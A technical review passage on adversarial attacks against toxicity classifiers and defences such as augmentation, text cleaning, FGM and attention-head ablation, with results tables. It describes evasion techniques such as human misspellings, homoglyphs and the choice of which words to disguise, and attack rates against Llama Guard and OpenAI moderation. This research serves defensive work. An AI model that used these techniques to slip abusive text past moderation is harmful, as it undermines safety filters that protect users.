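Zhu and colleagues tested the filtered examples by adding 197,734 of them to 1.48 million Jigsaw training comments. As a control, they trained on the same number of unfiltered examples. They also made TaeBench+, which adds harmless comments altered until a classifier flagged them. The attacks produced 102,667 of these, and 4,193 passed the filters, which this time kept texts the judges considered harmless. Of those, 1,510 went into the Jigsaw training data. A "balanced" version repeats each one about 130 times to match the number of toxic examples.

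The table shows each classifier's F1 and AUC on unaltered comments, the share of TaeBench's toxic test examples it missed, and the share of altered harmless comments it flagged.

| Classifier | Added training data | F1 | AUC | Toxic examples missed | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | None | 81.38% | 96.37% | 74.99% | 56.38% |
| DistilBERT | Unfiltered | 79.24% | 95.92% | 16.55% | 76.31% |
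| DistilBERT | TaeBench | 80.41% | 96.25% | 14.58% | 75.05% |
| DistilBERT | TaeBench+ | 81.87% | 96.71% | 12.66% | 65.52% |
| DistilBERT | Balanced TaeBench+ | 82.04% | 96.75% | 16.29% | 53.02% |
| Detoxify | None | 84.04% | 97.78% | 54.28% | 1.59% |
| Detoxify | Unfiltered | 82.61% | 97.31% | 22.92% | 23.81% |
| Detoxify | TaeBench | 82.82% | 97.49% | 23.25% | 23.02% |
| Detoxify | TaeBench+ | 82.95% | 97.49% | 22.80% | 20.63% |
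| Detoxify | Balanced TaeBench+ | 82.39% | 97.29% | 22.92% | 3.97% |

Nearly all the robustness came from adding attacked examples to the training data, whatever their quality. Filtering those examples reduced DistilBERT's miss rate by another two points but slightly increased Detoxify's, even though the test examples had passed the same filters. Filtering also recovered about half of the F1 that DistilBERT had lost on unaltered comments. The effect may be small partly because the filters only reduced label noise from about 11% to 6%.

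Label noise doesn't seem to be the main cause of the false alarms either. DistilBERT flagged about three-quarters of the altered harmless comments whether or not its training examples were filtered. In both cases, all the altered training texts were labelled "toxic", so the classifier could learn to treat signs of alteration as toxicity. The additions also raised the toxic share of the training set from 5% to about 16%. Including the 1,510 altered harmless comments cut DistilBERT's false alarms by ten points, and its F1 ended up above the original classifier's. A developer with limited time would probably gain more from altering some harmless comments than from building an elaborate filter.

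The false alarm rates are much higher than a site would see on ordinary comments, because these texts come from attacks designed to get them flagged. According to the table's caption, the texts all come from Jigsaw comments, but Detoxify's five figures correspond exactly to 2, 30, 29, 26 and 5 out of 126, the number of harmless test examples made from tweets. If Detoxify's rates were measured on those examples, its apparent recovery to 3.97% is based on five errors, and the two classifiers' false alarm rates aren't comparable.

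The same 25 attacks produced the training and test examples, although Zhu and colleagues describe the result as robustness to "unseen attacks". They also ran no new attacks against the retrained classifiers. AT1 also trained a DistilBERT classifier on attacked Jigsaw comments, and a new ToxicTrap attack on that classifier still succeeded 60% of the time. The 14.58% in the table therefore probably overstates the protection against an evader who keeps trying.

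Zhu and colleagues also ran the TaeBench test examples through existing moderation systems. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, missed 77.22% of the altered Jigsaw examples, compared with 43.83% of the unaltered toxic comments. OpenAI's moderation service missed 21.68% of the altered Jigsaw examples, which they report as an attack success rate, but it had missed 24.10% of the unaltered ones. The alterations apparently did not increase its misses on Jigsaw, perhaps because the toxicity filter had kept only texts that two other models could recognise as toxic. On the tweets, its miss rate rose from 24.86% to 36.41%.

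## Machine-made and human-written misspellings: NoisyHate

In the experiments so far, programs made the misspelled training copies. Training on them helps with real comments only if people disguise words in similar ways. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) checked this by searching for machine-made misspellings in comments people had posted.

The researchers used several programs to generate every variant they could of more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for those variants in 34 million comments from news sites. They also counted how many of all the variants of five offensive words had each been used by at least 50 different people on Reddit.

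| Source of variants | Found in news comments | Used by 50 or more people on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (letter edits and lookalikes) | 7.1% of 152,000 | 51.6% of 244 |
| VIPER (accented letters and other lookalikes) | 0.13% of 19,000 | 3.2% of 31 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.27% of 19,000 | 0% of 31 |
| ANTHRO (misspellings collected from human text) | 55.7% of 29,000 | 82.4% of 323 |

Le and colleagues conclude that machine-made misspellings look unnatural. For training, however, the number of real misspellings a method produces matters more than the percentage that are real. TextBugger produced about 11,000 variants that people use in news comments, compared with about 16,000 for ANTHRO, the researchers' own method. TextBugger's other 141,000 variants waste computing time but probably do little harm, apart from the few that form another word, such as "garage" for "garbage". DeepWordBug's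 result is not evidence about swapped or missing letters, because Le and colleagues describe it as a homoglyph attack.

People repeat letters ("diiirty"), insert hyphens ("de-pres-sion") and use capitals to bring out a second word ("democRATs"). A program that makes one random letter edit per word would not produce these misspellings, because each takes more than one edit. The searches don't show how many human misspellings the programs miss.

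### Collecting misspellings by sound

ANTHRO collects misspellings from 18.3 million texts, over two-thirds of them comments from news sites. It relies on SOUNDEX, an old system for indexing surnames by sound. SOUNDEX keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" get the same code. ANTHRO's version also treats characters that look like letters, such as "0", as those letters, and can keep the first two characters instead of one.

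To find variants of "stupid", the program looks up every word in its collection that has the same code, then discards those that are too many letter edits away. "Stuupid" passes both tests. "Sutpid", one of TextBugger's misspellings, fails the first because its code starts with "SU" instead of "ST".

In the attack experiments, Le and colleagues allowed only one edit. This excludes "diiirty" and "de-pres-sion", although such misspellings were part of the reason for building ANTHRO. It also excludes "idoit", because the standard edit distance counts a swap as two edits. Words that sound similar can also have different meanings. "Dumb" and "dump" differ by one letter and have the same code in ordinary SOUNDEX, so the program might offer one as a misspelling of the other.

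Le and colleagues showed crowd workers and professional annotators pairs of comments, one altered by ANTHRO and the other by TextBugger, and people preferred ANTHRO's misspellings. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ANTHRO scored 0.82 with the crowd workers and 0.75 with the professionals for preserving the meaning, and 0.71 and 0.70 for looking human-written. The annotators found "ign0rant" more believable than "ignorajt", for instance, and some judged by what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube.

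### Training on collected misspellings

Le and colleagues also tested these misspellings as a defence. They ran ANTHRO on a separate set of 34 million news comments, used the resulting misspellings to alter the training texts, and trained BERT on equal numbers of original and altered texts. They compared this with two other defences. One strips accents from the text, replaces homoglyphs and then runs the spelling corrector NeuSpell. The other is a small neural network that takes only the sound codes of the words as input.

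The table gives the attack success rates from *Perturbations in the Wild* on Jigsaw comments, the Davidson tweets and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. In the combined attack, the attacker can choose between ANTHRO's misspellings and TextBugger's.

| Attack | Defence | Jigsaw | Tweets | Personal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | None | 72% | 82% | 71% |
| ANTHRO | Cleaning | 65% | 65% | 60% |
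| ANTHRO | Training on collected misspellings | 41% | 30% | 35% |
| ANTHRO | Sound codes | 14% | 2% | 15% |
| Combined | None | 82% | 97% | 88% |
| Combined | Cleaning | 85% | 79% | 84% |
| Combined | Training on collected misspellings | 72% | 72% | 67% |
| Combined | Sound codes | 86% | 84% | 92% |

Training cut ANTHRO's average success rate from 75% to 35%, while cleaning cut it only to 63%. The attacker and the defender collected their misspellings from different texts, but they used the same program and partly the same kind of source, so many spellings must have been in both collections. This overlap is less of a flaw than it would be with generated noise, because people who disguise words also copy one another.

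The combined attack still succeeded 70% of the time after training. Training on human misspellings therefore doesn't prepare a classifier for machine-made ones. A defender should probably train on both, which Le and colleagues did not try. The sound-based network had the same problem in an extreme form. It resisted ANTHRO almost completely, because ANTHRO's variants keep the originals' sound codes, but it was the weakest of the three defences once the attacker could also change those codes.

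The paper gives F1 on unaltered text only for the undefended classifiers, so it is unclear how the training affected performance on ordinary text. It also compares the retrained BERT with Perspective API on 200 toxic comments. Perspective's score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when ANTHRO's misspellings replaced 25% of the words, and to 0.82 at 50%, while the retrained BERT's score stayed roughly level. Le and colleagues call the score precision, but if all 200 comments were toxic, it must be recall, and the test can't show whether the training led to more false alarms on ordinary text.

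### A test set of human misspellings

Two of ANTHRO's developers later helped to build the *NoisyHate* test set with it. Ye, Le and Lee (2025) argue that machine-generated perturbations lack some traits of human ones, and that a test should use misspellings that people have both written and checked.

An earlier version, *NoisyHate* (2023), used ANTHRO to find human-written variants and put them into Jigsaw comments in place of the normal spellings. Crowd workers then checked the results, which reduced 2,120 candidates to 1,707 and finally to 1,339. More than a third failed, so a developer who adds ANTHRO's output to the training data without checking it should expect a fair number of bad copies.

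Each altered comment has a clean version, so any difference in a classifier's score between the two comes from the spelling. BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective API made errors on the altered comments. Ye and colleagues also tested whether spelling correctors could restore the original words. ContiGuard, a more recent defence, uses NoisyHate as a test set.

NoisyHate puts real misspellings from elsewhere into Jigsaw comments whose writers spelled the words normally. Whoever wrote "dirrrty" may have wanted emphasis rather than to evade a filter. The dataset also inherits ANTHRO's bias towards variants that sound like the original word. A classifier trained on ANTHRO's misspellings would therefore have an advantage on NoisyHate, and a good score wouldn't show that the classifier can handle words broken up with dots or spaces.

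### Which words people would disguise

A defender also has to decide which words to misspell. An evader presumably disguises the word most likely to trigger the filter. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) asked three university graduates who were active on social media to think like such an evader. In each of 100 hateful tweets from the Davidson data, the graduates picked three words to disguise, in order of priority. Their agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

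Aggarwal and Zesch built a ranked dictionary from these choices. A word got 0.5 points each time someone made it their first choice, 0.33 for a second choice and 0.17 for a third. They then used the dictionary to choose one word to disguise in each test tweet, and compared the effect on the classifiers with that of other ways of choosing the word. The table shows the relative fall in F1 for the hateful class on the Davidson tweets, averaged over 12 kinds of disguise and a range of classifiers.

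| Words disguised | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| All words of more than three letters | 16% |
| One word, from the graduates' dictionary | 13% |
| One word, from a dictionary extracted from a trained model | 13% |
| One word, from general lists of hateful words | 11% |
| One random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| One random word | 3% |

The paper's abstract describes the damage from people's choices as "much more severe" than from a non-targeted dictionary. In the table, the gap between the graduates' dictionary and the general lists is only two points, while the gap between any of the dictionaries and random words is large. On racist and sexist tweets that contained few swear words, the general lists lowered F1 by only 1%, compared with 13% for the model's dictionary. But the graduates didn't annotate those tweets, so it is unknown how well human choices would have worked there.

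People did as much damage as an attacker with full access to the model, but the model's dictionary came from a single LSTM, and Aggarwal and Zesch used it against all the classifiers. An attacker who searched each classifier for its own weaknesses would probably do more damage.

Aggarwal and Zesch did not train a defence, but their results support perturbing the words an evader is likely to target, as Kurita and colleagues did. Disguising a random word lowers F1 by only 3%, so a classifier would learn little from most randomly edited copies. The defender's list of target words has to suit the kind of abuse on the site, but it doesn't have to match the evader's exactly, because a general list came close to the graduates' choices on the Davidson tweets.

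### Substitutes from deleted tweets

Some evasive spellings and slang terms appear in neither WordNet nor the counter-fitted vectors. Rusert and colleagues looked for them in 13 million deleted tweets. They discarded every tweet that any of four classifiers flagged as offensive, which left 8.5 million. They expected the rest to include abuse that users or moderators had noticed and the classifiers had missed. It must also include many harmless tweets, since people delete tweets for many reasons.

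They then continued training GloVe vectors, originally made from 2 billion tweets, on this collection. This added about 119,000 words to the vocabulary and changed which words were neighbours. For 59 offensive words, the nearest neighbour that Perspective didn't flag moved on average from 11th place to third. "Dispicable" moved from third place to first among the neighbours of "despicable".

The new vectors did not make attacks much stronger overall, apparently because ordinary Twitter vectors already contain plenty of evasive spellings. When the attack replaced the words that mattered most to a stand-in classifier, the average loss of recall rose from 22 to 26 points for one BERT classifier and stayed at 37 for another. For the other three systems, the loss shrank by two to five points.

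Crowd workers judged that 31 of 50 altered tweets kept their full meaning and 17 kept part of it. In one of those 17, "shameless pig" became "self-promotion baboon", which is odd but still an insult.

As a defence, Rusert and colleagues suggest regularly retraining classifiers on newly deleted tweets, but they didn't test this. Deletion doesn't reliably indicate toxicity, so adding the tweets as toxic examples would be risky. A safer method would be to use the new vectors to find substitutes for words in already labelled comments. These would include misspellings and slang that the counter-fitted vectors lack. But nobody has adjusted the new vectors to separate antonyms, so the substitutes would need more checking.

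### Cleaning the text first

A developer can try to restore altered words before classification instead of teaching the classifier to recognise them. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues built such a system for Facebook posts in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*. They tested it on engagement bait (content that asks for likes, comments or shares), so the results may not fully apply to toxicity.

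The system applies two rules to the text before passing it to the classifier. One removes repeated separators, turning "t-e-x-t" and "t e x t" back into "text". The other replaces lookalike characters with ordinary letters, including combinations such as "/\\" for "A". Neither rule corrects typos, stray punctuation or repeated vowels, so Bhalerao and colleagues developed word vectors called Continuous Word2Vec (CW2V) to handle them.

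Ordinary Word2Vec has no vector for a spelling that was not in its training text. CW2V starts by comparing a word's spelling with about 385 index words. For two different words *a* and *b*, the similarity is

$$s(a,b)=\frac{\min(|a|,|b|)}{L(a,b)}$$

where |*a*| is the number of letters in *a*, and *L* is the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one word into the other. For identical words, *s* is twice the length. If "idiot" were an index word, it would score 10 with itself, "idot" would score 4, "idoit" 2.5 and "lunch" 1. A small neural network converts the full list of scores into a vector, and learns to do so from words that occur near each other.

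This keeps a misspelling close to the original, but it can also confuse different words. Bhalerao and colleagues expect "probable" and "provable" to get the same list of scores. "Dumb" and "dump" could be confused in the same way, which would matter more for a toxicity classifier.

To test the system, they perturbed every word of more than two letters, using ten kinds of edit. They compared CW2V with BERT and with fastText, which builds a word's vector from short strings of characters. The table shows AUC before and after the edits. "Cleaning" means the two rules.

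| Model | Cleaning | AUC, unaltered posts | AUC, perturbed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW2V | Yes | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| BERT | No | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT | Yes | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| fastText, 5,000 posts | No | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| fastText, 5,000 posts | Yes | 0.763 | 0.723 |
| fastText, 10,000 posts | No | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| fastText, 10,000 posts | Yes | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| fastText, 5,000 posts and 5,000 perturbed posts | No | 0.786 | 0.649 |
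| fastText, 5,000 posts and 5,000 perturbed posts | Yes | 0.787 | 0.750 |

The paper's summary contrasts CW2V's small drop, from 0.70 to 0.67, with a drop from 0.76 to 0.64 for fastText (0.632 in the table). But the CW2V system used the cleaning rules and fastText did not. With the same rules, fastText scored 0.723 on perturbed posts, well above CW2V, and it also scored higher on unaltered posts, so a developer would do better to adopt the cleaning rules than the CW2V vectors.

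With the rules, AUC on unaltered posts stayed the same or rose by up to 0.002. This is an advantage over augmentation, which lowered precision on ordinary text in several of the experiments described earlier.

### Cleaning compared with augmentation

The Facebook results seem to favour cleaning by a wide margin. Replacing half of the 10,000 ordinary training posts with perturbed ones raised fastText's AUC under perturbation by only 0.014, while the cleaning rules raised it by 0.116. Using both was no better than cleaning alone. Le and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on misspellings reduced attacks much more than cleaning did.

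The two studies tested different edits. The cleaning rules were designed to undo five of the ten kinds in the Facebook test. ANTHRO's misspellings come from people and follow no fixed rule, so they are harder for a cleaning program to reverse. The Facebook study was also a weak test of augmentation. It appears that only the word vectors were trained on perturbed posts, while the classifier was trained on ordinary ones and so had no labelled examples of altered posts.

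The evidence for cleaning accents and lookalikes is strong. In Le and colleagues' tests, stripping accents reduced VIPER's success rate against RoBERTa from nearly 100% to between 5% and 17%. Rusert and colleagues replaced unusual characters using their official Unicode descriptions, which name the letter each one is based on. This cut the average loss of recall under VIPER from 37 points to 7. Separators are also worth removing. Of Aggarwal and Zesch's 12 disguises, hyphens or spaces between all the letters did the most damage on the Davidson tweets, but a simple rule can remove these separators.

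Converting text to lower case is even simpler. Alternating capitals lowered F1 by only 1% on the Davidson tweets because most classifiers in that study converted everything to lower case first. None of Le and colleagues' three cleaning steps converts text to lower case. That may be one reason ANTHRO still succeeded in 80% to 91% of cases after cleaning against RoBERTa, which distinguishes capitals.

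Correcting misspellings is much harder. Adding NeuSpell lowered TextBugger's success rate by 14.7 points on average, but ANTHRO's by only 7.5. Le and colleagues note that correctors learn from lists of common errors or from synthetic errors, and often assume that a misspelling is only a few edits from the original. An attacker can also keep trying until one spelling gets past the corrector. A corrector that guesses wrong may turn a harmless word into an insult.

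The sensible approach is to use rules to correct the misspellings they can reliably reverse, and augmentation for the rest. The training copies should go through the same cleaning as live comments, so that the classifier isn't trained on edits that cleaning removes from live comments. Le and colleagues withheld their full dictionary of misspellings to keep it from people who would use it for evasion. A large site can collect its own from its existing comments and repeat the search as spellings change.

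## Augmentation compared with two other defences on Jigsaw and ToxiGen

A developer can also harden a classifier without writing altered text, either by changing how the network trains or by switching off part of it afterwards. Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared augmentation with one defence of each kind in a study they first posted in September 2025 and later revised. They trained BERT and RoBERTa separately on Jigsaw comments and on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements, then attacked the four resulting classifiers.

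### The two datasets

The Jigsaw comments in this study come from a 2019 competition on unintended bias. People wrote them on Civil Comments, a news-comment platform that closed in 2017. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) counts about two million of them, 7.99% toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's natural test set keeps the original class balance, with 7.9% of comments toxic.

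For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. They gave it example sentences about a group, either harmless ("many impactful people are of asian descent") or subtly hateful, and it wrote similar ones. Half of the statements are toxic, but 98.2% contain no slurs or swear words, so someone trying to evade a ToxiGen classifier rarely has a slur or swear word to disguise.

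Each ToxiGen statement takes its label from the prompt used to generate it, but GPT-3 didn't always follow the prompt. When annotators checked a sample of 125 statements, they agreed with 95.2% of the benign labels but only 67.7% of the toxic ones, or about 82% overall. In some of the tests below, Furniturewala and Zubiaga's ToxiGen classifiers matched the labels of 83% to 87% of unaltered statements, slightly more than the annotators did, possibly because the classifiers had learned to recognise traces of the prompts.

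A small part of ToxiGen has even less reliable labels. For 14,174 statements, Hartvigsen and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3's choice of words, so that a hateful prompt would produce text that the classifier scored as benign. In their check, only 40.3% of the statements from hateful prompts were toxic.

### The attack and the three defences

The attack uses gradients to find which changes to the word vectors would most increase the classifier's error. A masked BERT model then supplies real words as substitutes, and the process repeats within a limit on how far the vectors may move. Besides evading detection by making toxic texts look benign, the attack also makes harmless texts look toxic.

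The augmentation defence trains the classifier on three clean texts for every perturbed one. This ratio corresponds to a λ of about a third in the training objective given earlier. Because the perturbed texts come from attacks on the classifier, the defence is a form of adversarial training.

The second defence, the fast gradient method (FGM), shifts the word vectors during training and leaves the words alone. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) calls this "continuous" adversarial training, as opposed to the "discrete" kind that edits text, and notes that it needs no linguistic knowledge. The method comes from Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. If **g** is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the word vectors in a text, the shift is

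$$\mathbf{r} = \epsilon\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert_2}$$

where ε sets its length. For a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, and ε = 1, the shift is (0.6, 0.8). This is roughly the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so it is much harder on the classifier than random noise of the same length. Training then lowers the loss on the shifted vectors as well as on the originals.

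Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text. They did not intend it as protection against an attacker, because the shifted vectors don't correspond to any words and an attacker would not normally have access to the vectors.

The third defence switches off attention heads, the parts of a network that determine how much each token's new vector draws on the other tokens. The standard sizes of BERT and RoBERTa have 12 layers, with 12 heads in each layer. Furniturewala and Zubiaga set the output of each head to zero in turn and measured how the loss on attacked texts changed. If the loss fell, the head had made the attack more effective. The defence switches off the two worst heads and requires no further training.

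### Results

The table shows accuracy on unaltered Jigsaw comments and on perturbed texts from both datasets. The perturbed texts include only those on which the attack succeeded, so the undefended classifiers score zero on them. In the first version of the study, which counted every text, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.85% to 78.55% on Jigsaw and from 84.5% to 2.8% on ToxiGen.

| Defence | Jigsaw, BERT: clean | Jigsaw, BERT: perturbed | Jigsaw, RoBERTa: clean | Jigsaw, RoBERTa: perturbed | ToxiGen, BERT: perturbed | ToxiGen, RoBERTa: perturbed |
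|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Augmentation | 88.7% | 65.8% | 83.6% | 59.1% | 45.3% | 58.9% |
| FGM, best epoch | 95.0% | 42.7% | 94.9% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Two heads off | about 94% | 65.7% | about 94% | 75.1% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga used half of the attacked texts to choose which heads to switch off, and the other half to score this defence on perturbed texts.

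On Jigsaw, switching off two heads matched augmentation for BERT and beat it by 16 points for RoBERTa, while barely lowering clean accuracy. On ToxiGen, augmentation beat the better of the other two defences by 10 points for BERT and 20 for RoBERTa, without lowering clean accuracy. But none of the ToxiGen scores on perturbed text is high, and only the augmented RoBERTa exceeded the 50% expected from random guessing.

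### Worse than never flagging anything

Augmentation lowered accuracy on unperturbed Jigsaw comments by 6.2 percentage points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. Both augmented classifiers were less accurate than a program that never flags anything, which would score 92.1% because that share of the test comments is harmless.

Out of 1,000 ordinary comments, 79 are toxic. The undefended BERT gets 51 wrong, a program that never flags anything gets 79 wrong, the augmented BERT 113 and the augmented RoBERTa 164. Even if the augmented classifiers missed every toxic comment, RoBERTa must have flagged at least 85 harmless ones and BERT at least 34. The true numbers are probably higher, because both classifiers presumably still catch some toxic comments. Augmentation doesn't always cause such a loss. Bespalov and colleagues' classifier kept its F1 of 0.823 on Jigsaw after training on ToxicTrap's copies.

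The class balance of the training mixture may have caused the drop in accuracy. If the mixture contained far more than 8% toxic texts, the classifier would learn to flag more comments, and most of the extra ones would be harmless. The same mixture would lower accuracy little on ToxiGen, where half of the statements are toxic. Retraining the classifier on only the clean part of the mixture would test this. If accuracy still fell below 92.1%, the perturbed copies would not be the main cause. Raising the threshold might also recover much of the lost accuracy.

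### One dominant head or a change in what gets flagged?

Furniturewala and Zubiaga have a different explanation for why the ranking of the defences changes between datasets. They argue that the Jigsaw classifiers depend on a single head, which the attack exploits, so switching that head off removes most of the weakness. In the ToxiGen classifiers, the weakness is spread over many heads, so retraining the whole network works better.

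The RoBERTa results fit this well. Switching off one head brought accuracy on perturbed Jigsaw comments to 71.6%, and switching off four more raised it only to 77.0%. The evidence for BERT is weaker, because accuracy rose from 50.9% with one head off to 84.7% with five. On ToxiGen, accuracy rose from 23.1% with one head off to 33.4% with five for BERT, and from 24.0% to 39.7% for RoBERTa. Each model's most vulnerable head was the same on both datasets.

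But another of their experiments suggests a simpler reason for the high Jigsaw scores. They varied the share of toxic comments in the test sets from 10% to 90% and measured the effect of switching off two heads. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Toxic share of test texts | BERT: clean accuracy lost | BERT: perturbed accuracy gained | RoBERTa: clean accuracy lost | RoBERTa: perturbed accuracy gained |
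|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 66.5 | 1.7 | 87.1 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 51.3 | 10.9 | 67.6 |
| 50% | 9.6 | 36.4 | 19.5 | 48.6 |
| 70% | 14.3 | 22.3 | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| 90% | 18.6 | 7.3 | 36.9 | 9.9 |

These figures make it possible to work out the gains for toxic and harmless comments separately. If *h* is the gain on perturbed harmless comments, *t* the gain on perturbed toxic ones, and *r* the toxic share, the overall gain is

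$$G(r) = (1-r)\,h + r\,t$$

For RoBERTa, the first and last rows give 0.9*h* + 0.1*t* = 87.1 and 0.1*h* + 0.9*t* = 9.9. The solution is *h* ≈ 97 and *t* ≈ 0, and it predicts the other three rows to within half a point. For BERT, *h* is about 74 and *t* is again about zero.

Switching off the heads therefore corrected most of the harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but almost none of the toxic comments that it had made look harmless. By the same calculation, recall on toxic comments that had not been attacked fell by about 21 points for BERT and 41 for RoBERTa, so switching off the heads is worse than no defence against evasion on Jigsaw.

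Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude from the experiment that these heads specialise in detecting toxic text. Without them, the classifier flags less, and on Jigsaw that is enough for a high score, because most of the perturbed comments are harmless. By their figures, only about a tenth of the attacked Jigsaw texts were toxic. A program that never flags anything would get the other 90% right, which is better than any defence in the results table. (RoBERTa's scores imply a toxic share closer to a fifth, but even then the program would score about 78%.)

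For ToxiGen, the calculation shows that with two heads off, BERT correctly flagged about 13% of the perturbed toxic statements and RoBERTa about 40%. Switching off heads therefore did more against evasion on ToxiGen than on Jigsaw, even though it seemed to work worse on ToxiGen. The Jigsaw classifiers may well have a dominant head, but the ranking of the defences doesn't show that it matters for catching disguised abuse.

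The Jigsaw score for augmentation has the same weakness. If a tenth of the perturbed comments are toxic, BERT could have scored 65.8% whether it caught nearly all of the disguised toxic comments or none of them. The ToxiGen result is better evidence for augmentation, at least for RoBERTa, because about 45% of the perturbed ToxiGen statements were toxic. A classifier that never flagged anything would score about 55%, and RoBERTa with augmentation scored 58.9%.

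### Old examples and the best epoch

The scores suggest that Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested the hardened classifiers on stored examples instead of attacking them again. They tested FGM after every epoch (one pass through the training data). For BERT on Jigsaw, each score they list individually corresponds to a whole number of texts out of 503, about a tenth of the 5,026 texts on which the attack had succeeded. The scores of the other three classifiers fit a tenth of their own attacked texts in the same way. A fixed test set would produce this pattern. They also used stored examples to test switching off heads.

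Testing on stored examples can be misleading, as Si and colleagues' experiment with film reviews showed. An undefended model retrained from a different random start got 77% of the stored examples right, more than any classifier in the results table got on perturbed texts. Augmentation and FGM both change the classifier's weights, so some of their apparent gain may come from retraining alone. Switching off a head doesn't prevent a new attack, because an attacker with the weights can compute gradients for the network with that head switched off.

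In Furniturewala and Zubiaga's tests, Llama Guard 2, a larger safety classifier from Meta, also resisted attacks reused from other models better than direct ones. Only 14.6% of the ToxiGen statements that had fooled BERT, and 8.3% of those that had fooled RoBERTa, also fooled Llama Guard 2. Direct attacks on Llama Guard 2 succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 statements, or 80%.

The FGM results also depend on when training stops. On Jigsaw, BERT's accuracy on perturbed comments rose to 42.7% after three epochs, then fell to 10.9% after the fourth and 6.0% after the fifth. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 69.0% after the first epoch to 12.4% after the second. On ToxiGen, the scores varied much less between epochs.

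For all four classifiers, the "best" epoch is the one with the highest score on the perturbed test texts. This favours FGM, because a developer cannot see the texts that future evaders will write, but the advantage is small. Choosing the epoch with the highest clean accuracy would have given 36.0% instead of 42.7% for BERT on Jigsaw and 33.8% instead of 38.7% for RoBERTa on ToxiGen, with no change for the other two. Training for all ten epochs would have given much lower scores on Jigsaw, where BERT ended between 11% and 20% and RoBERTa between 23% and 32%.

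Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the collapse on Jigsaw to the dominant heads, which they think make the loss change too sharply for FGM to train reliably. The mix of test texts may also explain it. If most of the perturbed comments are harmless, a classifier that becomes slightly quicker to flag unusual wording could misclassify many of them at once. RoBERTa's clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points in the same epoch that its score on perturbed comments fell by 57. Separate scores for toxic and harmless comments would show which explanation is right.

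### Differences between groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also compared texts about different groups, 20 in the Jigsaw data and all 13 in ToxiGen. In the first version of the study, they switched off the most vulnerable head for each group. On ToxiGen, accuracy on attacked statements rose by 51.35 points for statements about women and 29.83 points for those about Muslims. Some heads seemed to matter only for certain groups, such as one in the Jigsaw classifier for comments mentioning bisexual people. They conclude that attacks affect groups unequally because of the classifier's structure.

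The samples may be too small to support this. The figure for women matches 19 out of 37 statements. If the sample was that small, its margin of error would be about 16 points, and a gap of about 22 points between two groups picked from 13 would not be very surprising. Choosing the best of 144 heads separately for each group also inflates the gains, especially in small samples, unless the gains are measured on different texts.

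On Jigsaw, the groups also differ in how often the comments about them are toxic. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) describe how crowd workers marked the groups mentioned in 450,000 comments. Of the comments that mention men, 15% were toxic, as were 28% of those that mention homosexual people, compared with 8% of all comments. Some groups are rarely mentioned. Only 1,291 comments mention heterosexual people, and a test set would contain a fraction of those.

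Such differences could produce a large gap on their own. If switching off two heads in RoBERTa corrects 97% of perturbed harmless comments and no toxic ones, and the attacked comments have the same toxic shares as the full data, the gain would be about 82 points for comments about men and 69 for comments about homosexual people. This gap would appear even though the classifier treated both groups identically. The explanation works less well for ToxiGen, where about half of the statements about every group are toxic, although the attack may have succeeded more often on one class than the other.

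*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for machine learning models, avoids the problem on the same Civil Comments data. For each of eight groups, it measures the share of toxic comments flagged and the share of harmless comments passed, then scores a classifier by the lowest of these figures. Using this method on perturbed comments would show whether evaders can hide abuse of some groups more easily than abuse of others.

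## Perturbations the classifier was not trained on: ContiGuard and current moderation models

A developer who adds altered comments to the training data must choose which kinds of alteration to include, and evaders can then switch to another kind. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how well training on one kind protects against the others. They also built a classifier that learns new kinds as they appear.

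### Nine kinds of perturbation

Kang and colleagues built their dataset, DynEscape, from about 223,000 Jigsaw comments. They drew 20,000 toxic and 20,000 harmless comments and used a program to alter a fifth of the words in each, targeting a list of 5,600 words. The list combined published lists of swear words, words that raised Perspective's toxicity score, and words unusually common in toxic comments. They then kept altered comments that fooled existing detectors, such as the language model Llama 3. Each type has 2,584 training, 1,294 test and 430 validation texts.

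The table shows the accuracy of three existing detectors and ContiGuard on each type of perturbation. Toxic and harmless texts seem to be about equally common, so guessing would score around 50%.

| Type | Example | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | Detoxify | ContiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert symbols | i#dio!t | 77.2% | 66.2% | 61.6% | 85.6% |
| Repeat letters | iiiddiott | 64.6% | 52.2% | 63.8% | 87.2% |
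| Swap letters | idoit | 70.5% | 61.1% | 61.9% | 85.2% |
| Remove letters | idot | 60.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 84.0% |
| Homoglyphs | id10t | 64.8% | 50.8% | 57.0% | 90.4% |
| Mask letters | id\*\*t | 63.3% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 82.9% |
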